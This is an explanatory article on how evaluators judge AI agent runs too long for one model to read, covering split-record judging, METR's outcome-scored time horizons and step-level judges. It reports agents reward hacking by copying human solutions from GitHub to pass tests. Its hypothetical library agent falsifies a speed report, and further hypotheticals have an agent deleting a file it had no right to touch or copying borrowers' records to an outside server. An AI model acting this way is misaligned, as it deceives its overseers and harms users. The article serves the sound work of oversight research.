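# Evaluating agent runs and research results too long for one model to read at once

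## What it means to judge a run too long to read at once

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a task, takes an action with a tool (running a command, editing a file, searching the web), reads what the tool returns and chooses its next action. Agents can now do this for a long time. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, that model ran engineering work for days in the company's own tests, and coordinated hundreds of helper agents, sometimes more than a thousand. Someone then has to judge the work, and the record of how the agent did it can be too long for any model to read in one pass.

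Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's context window is the most tokens it can take in at once. A trajectory is the full record of one agent run: the agent's actions, what its tools returned, and any reasoning the developer logged. A judge is a model that scores or classifies another model's work.

Suppose a library asks an agent to make its catalogue search faster without making the results worse, and to write a report on the changes. The agent takes 5,000 steps, and each step adds 4,000 tokens to the trajectory, which comes to 20 million tokens. A judge with a window of one million tokens would have to fill it 20 times to read the trajectory once, and would never have more than a twentieth of it in view. (The agent had the same trouble. If its own window was that size, it wrote the report with most of the early steps out of view, working from whatever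 notes or summaries it had kept.)

The obvious remedy is decomposed evaluation: judging the work in parts and combining the partial verdicts. Researchers have already faced this problem with novels.

### Novels in 2021

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family to summarize whole books. The models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, but the books averaged more than 100,000 words. The length was also a problem for the labelers OpenAI paid to write and rate summaries, who needed over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarize it. Book summarization was a test case for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models on work that people cannot easily check.

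Their method, hierarchical summarization, began with a program that cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens. The model summarized each passage in at most 128 tokens. It then joined 10 to 13 of those summaries and summarized them together, repeating this level by level until one summary covered the book. At each level it also received as many earlier summaries as would fit, so that it had some background for passages from late in the book.

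Labelers rated summaries at every level, comparing each one only with the text it was made from. A person judging the summary of a long stretch of the book might see only the model's summaries of its passages, and none of the book itself. This was more than 50 times quicker than reading the whole book. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), the method could also handle books of any length, whatever the model's context length.

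Labelers who had read the whole book gave a little over 5% of the best model's summaries a 6 out of 7, and over 15% a 5, but the average score was well below that of human summaries. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than summaries at any single level of the tree, which Wu and colleagues attributed to errors accumulating up the tree. They would have liked labelers to judge each summary against the book itself, using the lower summaries as an aid and returning to the original when something looked confused, but they did not do this, partly because the models' context was short.

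Context windows then grew to 8,000 tokens, 32,000 and 128,000. Gemini 1.5 became the first model to accept a million tokens, and *What is a long context window?* (Gartenberg, 2024) describes how Google's researchers built its long window. Google's developer guide, *Long context*, equates a million tokens with eight average English novels or 50,000 lines of code. A book that OpenAI had to cut into 200 pieces now fit whole, with room for several more, and the tree of summaries began to look like a workaround for a limit that no longer existed.

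In late 2026 the large commercial models have context windows of about that size. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one million tokens for all four current Claude models. AI Toolbox, a third-party site, lists 1,048,576 for the Gemini 4 models, which is 512 times the window of 2021. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000, but the input can fill at most 922,000 of those, so the library's trajectory would take 22 requests.

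Two hundred passages of 600 tokens make 120,000 tokens, which would fill about 59 of the context windows Wu and colleagues had. The library's run fills 20 of today's windows. So for a judge built on a current Claude, Gemini or GPT model, a very long agent run is too long to read at once in roughly the way a novel was in 2021.

Reading a long run in full can be affordable. At Anthropic's price of $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, one pass over 20 million tokens costs $160, which is acceptable for a week of engineering but expensive for a benchmark with a thousand runs. OpenAI charges $10 per million for GPT-6 Astra and doubles the rate for any request above 272,000 tokens. Reading the same run would cost about $400 in requests that fill the context window and about $200 in requests below that threshold, so evaluators using Astra have a reason to split the record into smaller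 pieces even when larger ones would fit.

### What an evaluator can divide

"Judging in parts" can mean splitting the record, the question or the time of review. An evaluator can split any one of these without splitting the others, and each split loses something different.

Dividing the record means giving the judge one segment at a time. Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for analysing transcripts, does this automatically. The UK AI Security Institute built it with the company Meridian Labs, according to NIST, the US standards institute. The March 2026 release notes describe a scanner that splits a transcript into segments that fit the model's context window, then merges the results either by majority or with another model (Meridian Labs, 2026). One sample question in Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* is whether the agent failed because its environment was broken or misconfigured.

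*Counsel* (2026), a dataset of judged agent runs, divides runs into much smaller parts. A step-level judge gives a verdict on each action, and for each one it receives only the agent's input and output at that step. It receives nothing from later steps and none of the verdicts on earlier ones. Hierarchical summarization also divides the record, and it loses detail at every level.

An evaluator who divides the question asks several narrower questions about the same record. For the library, these might be whether search is faster, whether the results are as good as before, and whether the report is true. A criteria tree repeatedly splits a goal into weighted sub-goals until each item is small enough to mark pass or fail. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), an evaluation of agents that operate a computer, divides the question but not the record. Its judge receives an entire run, sometimes hundreds of steps,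 in a single request. For each step, the judge decides which of the task's subgoals the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible at that point, and whether the agent made progress on it. Several families of models could not read a whole run at once and returned errors about payload size, the number of images or the context window.

Dividing the question can help even when the whole run fits in the judge's context window. Google reports that Gemini finds a single planted fact in a long text about 99% of the time, but says accuracy drops when there are several facts to find. Finding 100 facts at 99% accuracy would probably take 100 requests, each containing the full text. Usable context, the length up to which a model still finds and combines what matters, is often shorter than the context window, so a trajectory of 900,000 tokens may fit in the window and still be too long to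 judge reliably.

Dividing review over time, or checkpoint review, means inspecting the work at set points while the run is still going on. A reviewer who looks at the library's code after step 1,000 can stop a bad plan before the agent follows it for another 4,000 steps. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), a study of models that choose and assess actions in long tasks, found that models could recognize the contribution of actions they overlooked when acting themselves if they had the whole trajectory and were judging whether the action had helped achieve the goal. A judge working during the run has only the steps so far.

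### Two ways to avoid cutting by hand

Outcome scoring grades only the final product. The library could time a thousand queries on the new search program and compare the results with the old ones without reading the trajectory. The trajectory's length then wouldn't matter, but the library would miss anything the agent did that didn't affect the product.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) measured what a judge can miss when it sees only the outcome of a run. He built a simulated support desk, generated correct runs from a script, and planted single faults in copies of them. A judge with 14 billion parameters, given only the customer's request and the final reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs across four types of fault that leave the reply unchanged. It had detected nothing, because its input for each of these runs was word for word the same as for the clean run, and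 it flagged clean runs at the same rate. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of those types and none of 100 clean runs. The experiment is little evidence about the effect of length, because the outcome-only judge failed for a different reason: its input left out the evidence of the fault.

A searching judge has tools and chooses which parts of the record or product to open before it gives a verdict. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai et al., 2026) formalizes how such a judge differs from an ordinary one. An ordinary judge is a function ŷ = J(x, C), whose verdict ŷ depends only on the work being evaluated, x, and the material the evaluator supplies with it, C. An agentic judge, the survey's wider category that includes searching judges, starts from a state s₀ that holds the work and any instructions. At each turn t it takes an action aₜ, such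 as opening a file or rerunning a test, gets back an observation oₜ, and updates its state to sₜ₊₁. It bases the verdict on its state when it stops.

Given the library's run, such a judge might begin with the report, list its claims, and search the trajectory for the measurement behind each one. It still reads the run in parts, but it chooses each part based on what it has already found, whereas a fixed program would split the run every 250 steps. You et al. also give a reason for searching that applies to runs of any length. The decisive evidence may be in a workspace file, a database or a live web page that nobody copied into the log, so a judge could miss it even with a context window large enough to hold the whole log.

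### Why partial verdicts may not add up

At step 300, the library's agent times the old search program at 120 milliseconds per query. At step 4,900, it writes in its report that the new program takes 90 milliseconds, half as long as the old one, which it now puts at 180. An evaluator has split the trajectory into 20 segments of 250 steps. Segment 2 passes because its measurement is sound, and segment 20 passes because the report is clear and its arithmetic is right. The other 18 pass too. But the report is false, and no rule for combining 20 passes can reveal this, because the error is visible only when segments 2 and 20 are compared, and no judge read them together.

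Merging segment verdicts by majority vote can also hide a single bad act. If an agent deletes a file it had no right to touch in one of 20 segments and behaves well in the other 19, the vote is 19 to 1 that nothing happened. Majority voting suits questions whose answer should be much the same throughout a run. For a single bad act, one positive segment should be enough to flag the run, though a false alarm in any segment would then flag it too.

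Checking every pair of segments would be expensive and would still miss a fault that only shows when three distant passages are read together. Both segments in a pair have to fit in the window, so the segments must shrink to half a million tokens, which makes 40 of them and 780 pairs. The judge would read 780 million tokens, 39 times the length of the run, for about $6,240 at Claude Fable 5.2's input price. It would cost less to have each segment's judge pass on a summary with its verdict. That works only if the summary of segment 2 includes the 120 milliseconds, and nothing at that point indicates that this figure, out of thousands, will matter 4,600 steps later.

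Wu and colleagues encountered this problem with fiction, and warned that decomposition "could be fundamentally limiting". In a mystery, a detail may become important only when a later chapter explains it. Resentment between two characters may build through moments too slight to include in any chapter summary, even though together they are what the book is about. Splitting the text can also introduce errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, and the chapter makes clear that this is for a dance. The model, which had only the passage, reported a marriage proposal.

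Some misuse of AI systems is visible only across many requests. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a request to click a button on a website, which may be ordinary software testing or part of a click farm that defrauds advertisers. A reviewer can tell which only by looking at the requests together.

Other faults are in one place, and a judge misses them because everything afterwards looks right. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) shows a 115-step recording of a logo design in which the instruction asks for a triangle but a pentagon appears. The recolouring and the export then go exactly as requested. Segment-by-segment judging could catch this if the judge of the drawing steps also has the original instruction. The library's false report is harder to catch because the 120 milliseconds was a result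 of the run, so no one could have given it to the judges in advance.

### Gone, postponed or changed

One possible view is that evaluators no longer need to split long agent runs into parts and should put the whole record into the context window. Google comes closest to this view, though it is writing about long inputs in general, not evaluation. Google Cloud's *Long context* lists summarizing and filtering among the strategies for small windows, and recommends putting everything into the window as the new default. Google's version for developers is softer and allows that the older techniques are still useful in some situations. *OSWorld-Pro*, which uses a single request per run, is an example of this approach in evaluation.

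Another view is that long context windows only postponed the need to split records by a few years, and that evaluators go back to splitting once the records outgrow the windows. None of the sources defends this view, but some of the practice fits it. In February 2025, Sumers and colleagues wrote that a model at Anthropic could review only one interaction at a time because of context length, and had to work from summaries beyond that. Automatic splitting came to Inspect Scout a year later, when million-token windows were already on sale.

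The remaining answer is that the need has changed form. Evaluators still divide the work, but the judge now decides where to look and also seeks evidence outside the record. You et al. come closest to this view, arguing that a reliable verdict often requires a judge that can gather evidence it was not given. The labelers Wu et al. imagined, who could consult both the summaries and the book, would have worked in much the same way.

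These answers lead to different expectations about records that fit into one window. If only size matters, a judge that reads such a record whole should do at least as well as one that searches it. Lù and colleagues tested both methods on recordings of people using desktop software, each paired with an instruction that the recording either satisfied or narrowly missed. They averaged each judge's accuracy on the satisfied and the missed cases, so guessing scores 50%. On the harder tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 68.6% when it received the full recording in one request and 80.9% when it searched with tools. Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open-weight model, did worse with search, scoring 70.4% compared with 77.6% for the full recording. So searching can help considerably even when the record fits into one window, at least for a judge that searches well. The median recording in the benchmark had 121 steps, about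 a fortieth as many as the library's run.

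## Scoring only the result: METR's day-long and week-long software tasks

The simplest way to evaluate a trajectory that is too long to read is to score only its outcome. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, uses this method for the best-known measure of how much work AI agents can do, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the working time a skilled human needs for the task.

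### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times how long people take to do the tasks. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to work as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of most tasks as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one person needs four hours and another needs nine, the task counts as six hours long, because six is the square root of 4 × 9. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the time a tester needed when checking the task.

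*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives two examples. One is to speed up a Python tool that simulates trades, using custom code for graphics chips and without changing what the tool does, which takes a human programmer about eight hours. The other is to fix the control algorithm of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip, which takes about 30 hours.

METR then gives a model a set of tools and launches six independent runs on each task, with a limit on tokens and time. The tasks have clear success criteria, so a program can score the result. From those scores METR fits a logistic curve for the chance of success. If t is the human time for a task, h is the model's time horizon and b is a number for how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, the curve is

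P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When t equals h, the chance is one half for any b. The chance is 80% when t equals h divided by 4^(1/b). If b were 1, a model with a time horizon of 27 hours would have at least an 80% chance only on tasks of 6.75 hours or less.

The 50% success rate is also an average over uneven results. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

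The method needs tasks that the model fails, and METR has had trouble keeping enough of them. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). In February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks. METR's estimate for it was about 14.5 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to eight or 20 hours. In May METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

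*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports METR's results on new, harder tasks. On tasks with checkable answers, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

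The models did worse on tasks that called for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A likely reason is that developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding. This is easy when a program can check the answer, but harder when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as when a researcher picks a new direction. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

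METR's researchers had to score the proposed evaluations themselves. So at the point where models looked weakest, automatic outcome scoring was no longer available.

### Tenfold a year

Doubling every 3.6 months is roughly a tenfold increase each year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). If the trend continued from 27 hours, models would reach week-long tasks (40 working hours) in about two months and month-long tasks (160 working hours) in a little over nine. In April 2026 Lee assumed a doubling every six or seven months and expected week-long tasks in 2027 and month-long ones in 2028. At the newer rate, both would arrive in 2027.

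In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Whether METR's stronger professionals tended to get the harder tasks remains untested. If they did, the doubling time could be wrong too.

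A tenfold increase in human time may not mean the same increase in difficulty at every task length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI changes with human time. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for a model. Outside that range, difficulty rises close to linearly with the logarithm of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Today's best models are well past the two-to-30-minute range, so it does not account for the recent growth in time horizons.

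Context windows grew about this fast for a while, from 2,048 tokens in 2021 to a million in 2024, doubling about every four months. Then the growth largely stopped. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours. If trajectories had grown in proportion, and a run just filled a judge's context window in early 2025, the equivalent run today would fill 27 of those windows.

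But that last figure is not a measurement, because the hours a person needs for a task don't determine how many tokens an agent will use on it. METR stresses that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent works on it. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go and need to look up less. METR checks after each evaluation that the model had enough tokens, but does not publish the limit with its method.

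Suppose two agents both finish a task that takes a person 27 hours, and each step adds 4,000 tokens to the trajectory, as in the library's run. If one agent needs 200 steps and the other needs 2,000, the first leaves a record of 800,000 tokens, which fits into one context window, and the second leaves a record of eight million. A better model might well leave the shorter record, so time horizons could grow to some extent without giving a judge more to read.

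METR's definition of a long task bears more directly on judging in parts. Its typical long task is like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who knows what they have already tried. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. A search for needles in a 10-million-word haystack doesn't qualify either, for the same reason.

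A judge's work also varies in how easily it can be divided. Twenty judges can share a search for a deleted file in the library's 20 million tokens. Deciding whether the agent was right to abandon its first search index at step 3,000 is much harder to divide, because the reasons may be anywhere in the earlier steps. METR selects tasks that people cannot easily divide among themselves, and the records of such tasks are probably harder than most to judge in segments. This strengthens the case for testing only the result.

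### Code that passes its tests

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared automatic tests with human review on the same work. It used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to complete each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task without seeing the tests that the human author had written for it.

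The agent passed all of those tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then took one random run per task and asked whether a maintainer could merge the agent's change into the project without substantial extra work. They reviewed 15 changes, and none met that standard. The reviewers looked for five kinds of fault:

| Fault | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed the tests (4) |
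| --- | --- | --- |
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-rule or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests separated working code from broken code fairly well, as the top row shows. Passing made little difference to the other four faults, but the right-hand column covers only four changes, so each one moves a figure by 25 percentage points. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to get a change that had passed the tests ready to merge, about a third of the time the original work took. It called these estimates rough and subjective, and the original authors were not involved in making them.

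Both projects have stricter standards than most software, and METR used a basic agent with an early-2025 model. Later agents have done better, but the gap hasn't closed. METR's *Notes* summarize a March 2026 study of recent agents on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that scores code changes with the original authors' tests. The projects' maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed. Since the tasks and reviewers differed, the move from none to about half is not a clean measure of progress. But test scores on that benchmark still overstated the usable work by about a factor of two, months after models had begun to score highly on it.

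All the faults in the table are in the code the agent submitted, so a reviewer can find them without reading the trajectory. These studies support examining that code more thoroughly, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone needs to read any of a long run's trajectory.

### Success by the wrong route

Evidence of cheating, however, may exist only in the run. The August study had several clear cases, in which the agent found the human author's finished solution on GitHub, where the projects publish their code. A copied solution would pass the tests, since the same person wrote both, and a reviewer who sees only the code might well approve it. METR excluded these runs, checked every other run on the same tasks by hand, and found a few more cases.

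METR routinely checks its time-horizon runs for reward hacks, in which the agent gets the score without doing the task as intended. After the runs finish, language models and keyword searches flag possible cases, and staff flag others themselves. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide on any score changes. An evaluation involves about a thousand runs and takes at least one to two weeks, partly because of restarts when the infrastructure or a task breaks.

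So even METR's outcome scoring includes some reading of trajectories. Software picks out suspicious runs, and people read those. If neither the software nor the staff notice that a run cheated, it keeps its score. That could matter a good deal on the longest tasks, because there are few of them and, as Becker's remark about Claude Opus 4.6 shows, a single one can greatly change the estimate for a strong model.

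Cost is a weak reason not to have a model read every run. If the average trajectory were a million tokens long, one pass over a thousand of them would cost $8,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's input price. Lee reports that METR pays its human programmers at least $50 an hour, so a single human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least as much. The harder problem is that the model might not recognize a subtle cheat.

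Cheating may be getting rarer. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Evaluators would then have fewer scores to correct, but they would still have to check each new model before relying on it.

Some products have no ready-made test, so a person has to judge them. METR's Nikola Jurkovic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to reimplement two commercial card games, *Slay the Spire* and *Balatro*, as programs that run in a text terminal, and wrote up observations from the two runs in March 2026. METR classes the write-up as rough and unpolished work. Tests could check that a given card does the right amount of damage. Someone who knows the original is well placed to judge whether the whole program, with its hundreds of cards and interacting rules,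 amounts to the same game. But an expert can review only a small number of runs this closely, perhaps two but hardly a thousand.

### How far better tests would help

Much of the table above reflects bad tests rather than a flaw in outcome scoring, and better tests would fix it. Programs already exist that check formatting and types, or measure how much of the code a set of tests runs, and an evaluator could add them to the score with almost no extra work. Blocking access to GitHub would have stopped the copying. Documentation is harder to score, because a program can confirm that it exists but not that it is clear. METR raised the possibility that model judges could score such qualities, in which case the gap between passing tests and producing usable work would be less likely to be a fundamental barrier.

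Better tests could even catch the library's false report, which 20 segment judges missed. An evaluator who still has the old search program can time it again, get 120 milliseconds instead of the reported 180, and know the claim is false without opening the trajectory. But someone must think of that test. A report with 40 factual claims might need 40 tests, and some claims will concern things nobody can rerun, such as why the agent rejected another design.

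The reply holds best for tasks where the person setting the work can state in advance everything that matters about the result, and a program can check it. The eight-hour job on the trading tool comes close, because the new version must give the same outputs as the old one and anyone can measure its speed. A mathematical proof that a computer can check comes even closer. Models have also improved fastest in these areas. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

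It holds less well for much of the work people do for a living. Lee points out that real tasks connect to other tasks, that goals change along the way, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did the job well. He expects these complications to matter more as tasks stretch to weeks and months. Some results also take longer to appear. The library can measure its search speed in an afternoon, but may need a year to learn whether its staff can maintain the new code.

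Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the difference by comparing time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times Google's. The size of the ratio is open to dispute, because Naam converted scores on a general capability index into time horizons instead of using METR's direct measurements. He acknowledges the objections that the index may be a poor choice and that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of scoring, since benchmark tasks are tidier than office work in several ways. Still, a factor of 33 is too large for missing documentation and formatting errors to explain much of it.

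Product tests cannot detect conduct that leaves the product unchanged, even if the tests are improved or run at intervals during a build. This is why the outcome-only judge in Mohammadi's support desk missed every planted fault. If the library's agent had copied borrowers' records to an outside server to tune its rankings, the search program would still pass any test of speed or accuracy. The evidence would be in the trajectory, perhaps in a single step out of 5,000.

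## Judging every step: computer-use and tool-use runs

A step-level judge may find that one step, because it judges every action in the run. The idea comes from training models to solve maths problems. A developer can reward the model only for the right final answer, or for each correct step, which is called process supervision. Rewarding only the answer teaches the model little when a 30-line solution goes wrong, because the mistake could be in any line. It also rewards solutions in which two mistakes cancel out. To reward steps, a person or a model has to judge them, and researchers built datasets for this purpose. One of them, PRM-800K from 2023, breaks solutions into steps so that a judge can locate the first error.

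NVIDIA's researchers drew on PRM-800K for *OSWorld-Pro*, which they released in September 2026, but they asked what each step contributed to a list of subgoals instead of whether it was correct. They had to make this change because an agent that opens the wrong menu can close it and carry on, whereas everything that follows from a wrong line of algebra is suspect. A task may also have several good routes to the same result.

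### One request for the whole run

In one *OSWorld-Pro* task, the agent has to prepare a quarterly business review, consisting of a spreadsheet with a chart, a report that uses the spreadsheet's figures, and a slide show that includes the chart. This task has 13 subgoals. The benchmark has 305 tasks with an average of 9.2 subgoals each, which the agent has to complete in order. The runs that people labelled average 55 steps, and the longest has 149. Each step includes a screenshot, the agent's reasoning and the code for its action, usually a click or some typing.

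Twenty-five annotators and reviewers spent more than 5,000 hours on the labels. They labelled each step for the same things as the judge: the subgoal pursued, its feasibility, progress and completion. Each task took an annotator five to 20 hours. A reviewer then labelled the same run without seeing the annotator's answers. The two agreed closely. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.99 for the subgoal pursued, 0.94 for completion, 0.87 for progress and 0.85 for feasibility.

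The best model judge was GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting. The table compares its labels and the human reviewers' labels with the annotators' labels. The step-level scores are macro-F1, which averages accuracy-like scores for the "yes" and "no" labels so that a judge cannot do well by always giving the more common answer. A perfect score is 100.

| What the judge had to get right | GPT-5.6 Sol | Human reviewer |
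| --- | --- | --- |
| Step: which subgoal the agent was pursuing | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Step: whether the subgoal was feasible | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Step: whether the step made progress | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Step: whether the step completed the subgoal | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Step: average of the four | 82.0 | 95.4 |
| Subgoal: whether the agent completed it by the end | 94.1 | 95.6 |
| Task: percentage of subgoals completed (100 minus the average error) | 93.0 | 96.0 |

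The judge was too optimistic about feasibility. The annotators considered the subgoal infeasible at 15.3% of steps, the judge at only 5.1%. With reasoning switched off, the same model considered it infeasible at 9.7% of steps, and its feasibility score was also higher. The researchers suspect that feasibility and progress are partly matters of opinion. A menu option may seem missing until the agent opens the right submenu, and a step that adds both a feature and a bug to a program could count as progress or not.

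The judge's weaker progress labels matter less for the benchmark's ranking, which is based on completed subgoals, where the judge comes close to a person. But the researchers also report how often each agent's clicks make progress, from 29.6% for Qwen 3.5 122B to 92.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, and those figures depend on the progress labels. The 63-point gap between these two agents is probably real, but a gap of three points might not be.

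The ranking is sensitive to the judge's errors because an agent gets credit for a task only if it completes every feasible subgoal. If the judge is right about 94.1% of subgoals and its errors are independent, it will be right about all nine subgoals of a typical task only 58% of the time (0.941⁹). A human reviewer would be right 67% of the time. Errors probably cluster in the difficult runs, which would raise both figures. The 93.0 in the table's last row is a more lenient measure, since a judge that gets one of nine subgoals wrong loses only 11 points on that task.

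Step labels revealed details that outcome scoring cannot. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal. A program that checked the finished files would have given that run full marks. It would also have given zero to both an agent that failed at the first subgoal and one that failed at the ninth.

### Why NVIDIA stopped dividing the run

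The researchers first used a separate request for every subgoal at every step. A run of 55 steps with nine subgoals needs 495 requests to establish which subgoal each step served. These requests can all run at once, but one that contains only step 40 doesn't show which subgoals the agent had reached by step 39. The researchers then tried one request per step, in order, and included the subgoals the judge had assigned to earlier steps. That took 55 requests, and each had to wait for the one before it. They noticed that the judge was mostly reusing information from earlier requests, so they put the whole run into one request.

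Such a request can include hundreds of screenshots and take up 500 megabytes. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted it, while Claude, Gemini and open-weight models failed. For models with million-token windows, the main obstacle was more likely the provider's limit on images or megabytes per request than the number of tokens. The average request was 144,566 tokens by OpenAI's count, about a seventh of such a window, and at the same rate per step the longest labelled run would take about 390,000. The researchers expect the method to work with other models as providers' infrastructure improves.

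The single request was also cheap, at about $250 to judge all 305 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and $15 with the smallest model in the family. The researchers said they made the change because of the number of requests, the waiting and the repetition, so their account doesn't show which design was most accurate.

*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) compared the accuracy of two versions of a judge on runs in which agents operated a simulated iPhone for up to 50 steps. The version that received the whole run agreed with people on 89% of 128 runs. The version that assessed each screenshot independently was more lenient and no better at telling success from failure, so *iOSWorld* kept the whole-run judge.

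### One request for every step

*Counsel* (June 2026) keeps the division into steps that NVIDIA abandoned. The agent's input at each step includes the earlier conversation, so the judge of step 40 can use steps 1 to 39 as context, but nothing later. This kind of judge can also work during a run, and could prompt the agent to try again before a bad action does any harm.

In this design, the judge rereads the early steps many times. If every step adds the same amount of text, doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples what the judge has to read. In the library's run, the agent's window of a million tokens would be full after 250 steps. Each of the remaining 4,750 requests could contain up to a million tokens, so the judge might read as many as 4.9 billion tokens over the whole run. At Claude Fable 5.2's input price, that would cost about $39,000 before any discount for repeated text, compared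 with $160 for reading the trajectory once. For a run that long, an evaluator would have to show the judge much less of the earlier steps.

The *Counsel* dataset covers 225 runs on the benchmarks τ-bench, where agents handle customer service for a shop, and DA-Code, where they analyse data by writing programs. Open-weight models served as both agents and judges. Three data scientists, each with over ten years' experience, checked the judges' 1,131 criticisms. Unlike the judges, they could read the whole run, including what happened after the step in question. They needed only 20 to 30 minutes per run because they checked only the flagged steps. On 15 runs that all three checked, their agreement was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same end points as Cohen's kappa but allows more than two raters.

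| Judge | Criticisms | Right place, right reason | Right place, poor reason | Should not have flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

These percentages pool both benchmarks. *Counsel*'s headline figures for its strongest judge are slightly higher, at about 88% for the location of the error and 65% for the reasoning. By either set of figures, the better judges located a real error but explained it badly in roughly a quarter of their criticisms. That is tolerable if the evaluator only wants to know where to look, but worse if a developer uses the explanations to repair the agent or gives them to the agent as advice.

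The annotators looked only at runs in which at least one judge had flagged something, so nobody knows how many errors all the judges missed. GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning located 362 real errors and Qwen3 located 216, so Qwen3 found at most 60% of the errors in these runs, although its flags were the most accurate.

Some false flags arise because the judge sees the run only up to the step it is judging. In one DA-Code run, a judge treated a reasonable intermediate step as an error because the agent hadn't yet done the rest of the work. A person who saw the later steps could tell that the criticism was premature. A judge that can't see later steps also could not produce some of *OSWorld-Pro*'s labels. If an agent finishes a subgoal, then starts over with another method, the annotators mark the subgoal complete only in the final attempt, but nothing in the record of the first attempt shows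 that there will be a second.

### How much of a long record a judge can use

A judge that receives the whole run may not use the later steps. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested seven models as monitors on sessions of two to 64 turns. Each monitor received two executions of the same request and a rule for comparing them. Five of the seven did as well on the long sessions as on the short ones, or better by up to nine points. The other two, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen 2.5 72B, were nearly perfect on short sessions but lost up to 39 points on long ones and ended barely above chance. This drop could not have been predicted from their short-session scores.

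The average over all seven models declines smoothly with length, but no individual model follows that pattern. The models are old, and newer ones may do better. But 64 turns is about the length of an average *OSWorld-Pro* run, so an evaluator cannot assume that only very long records cause trouble. Evaluators should test a judge on records as long as the ones it will judge.

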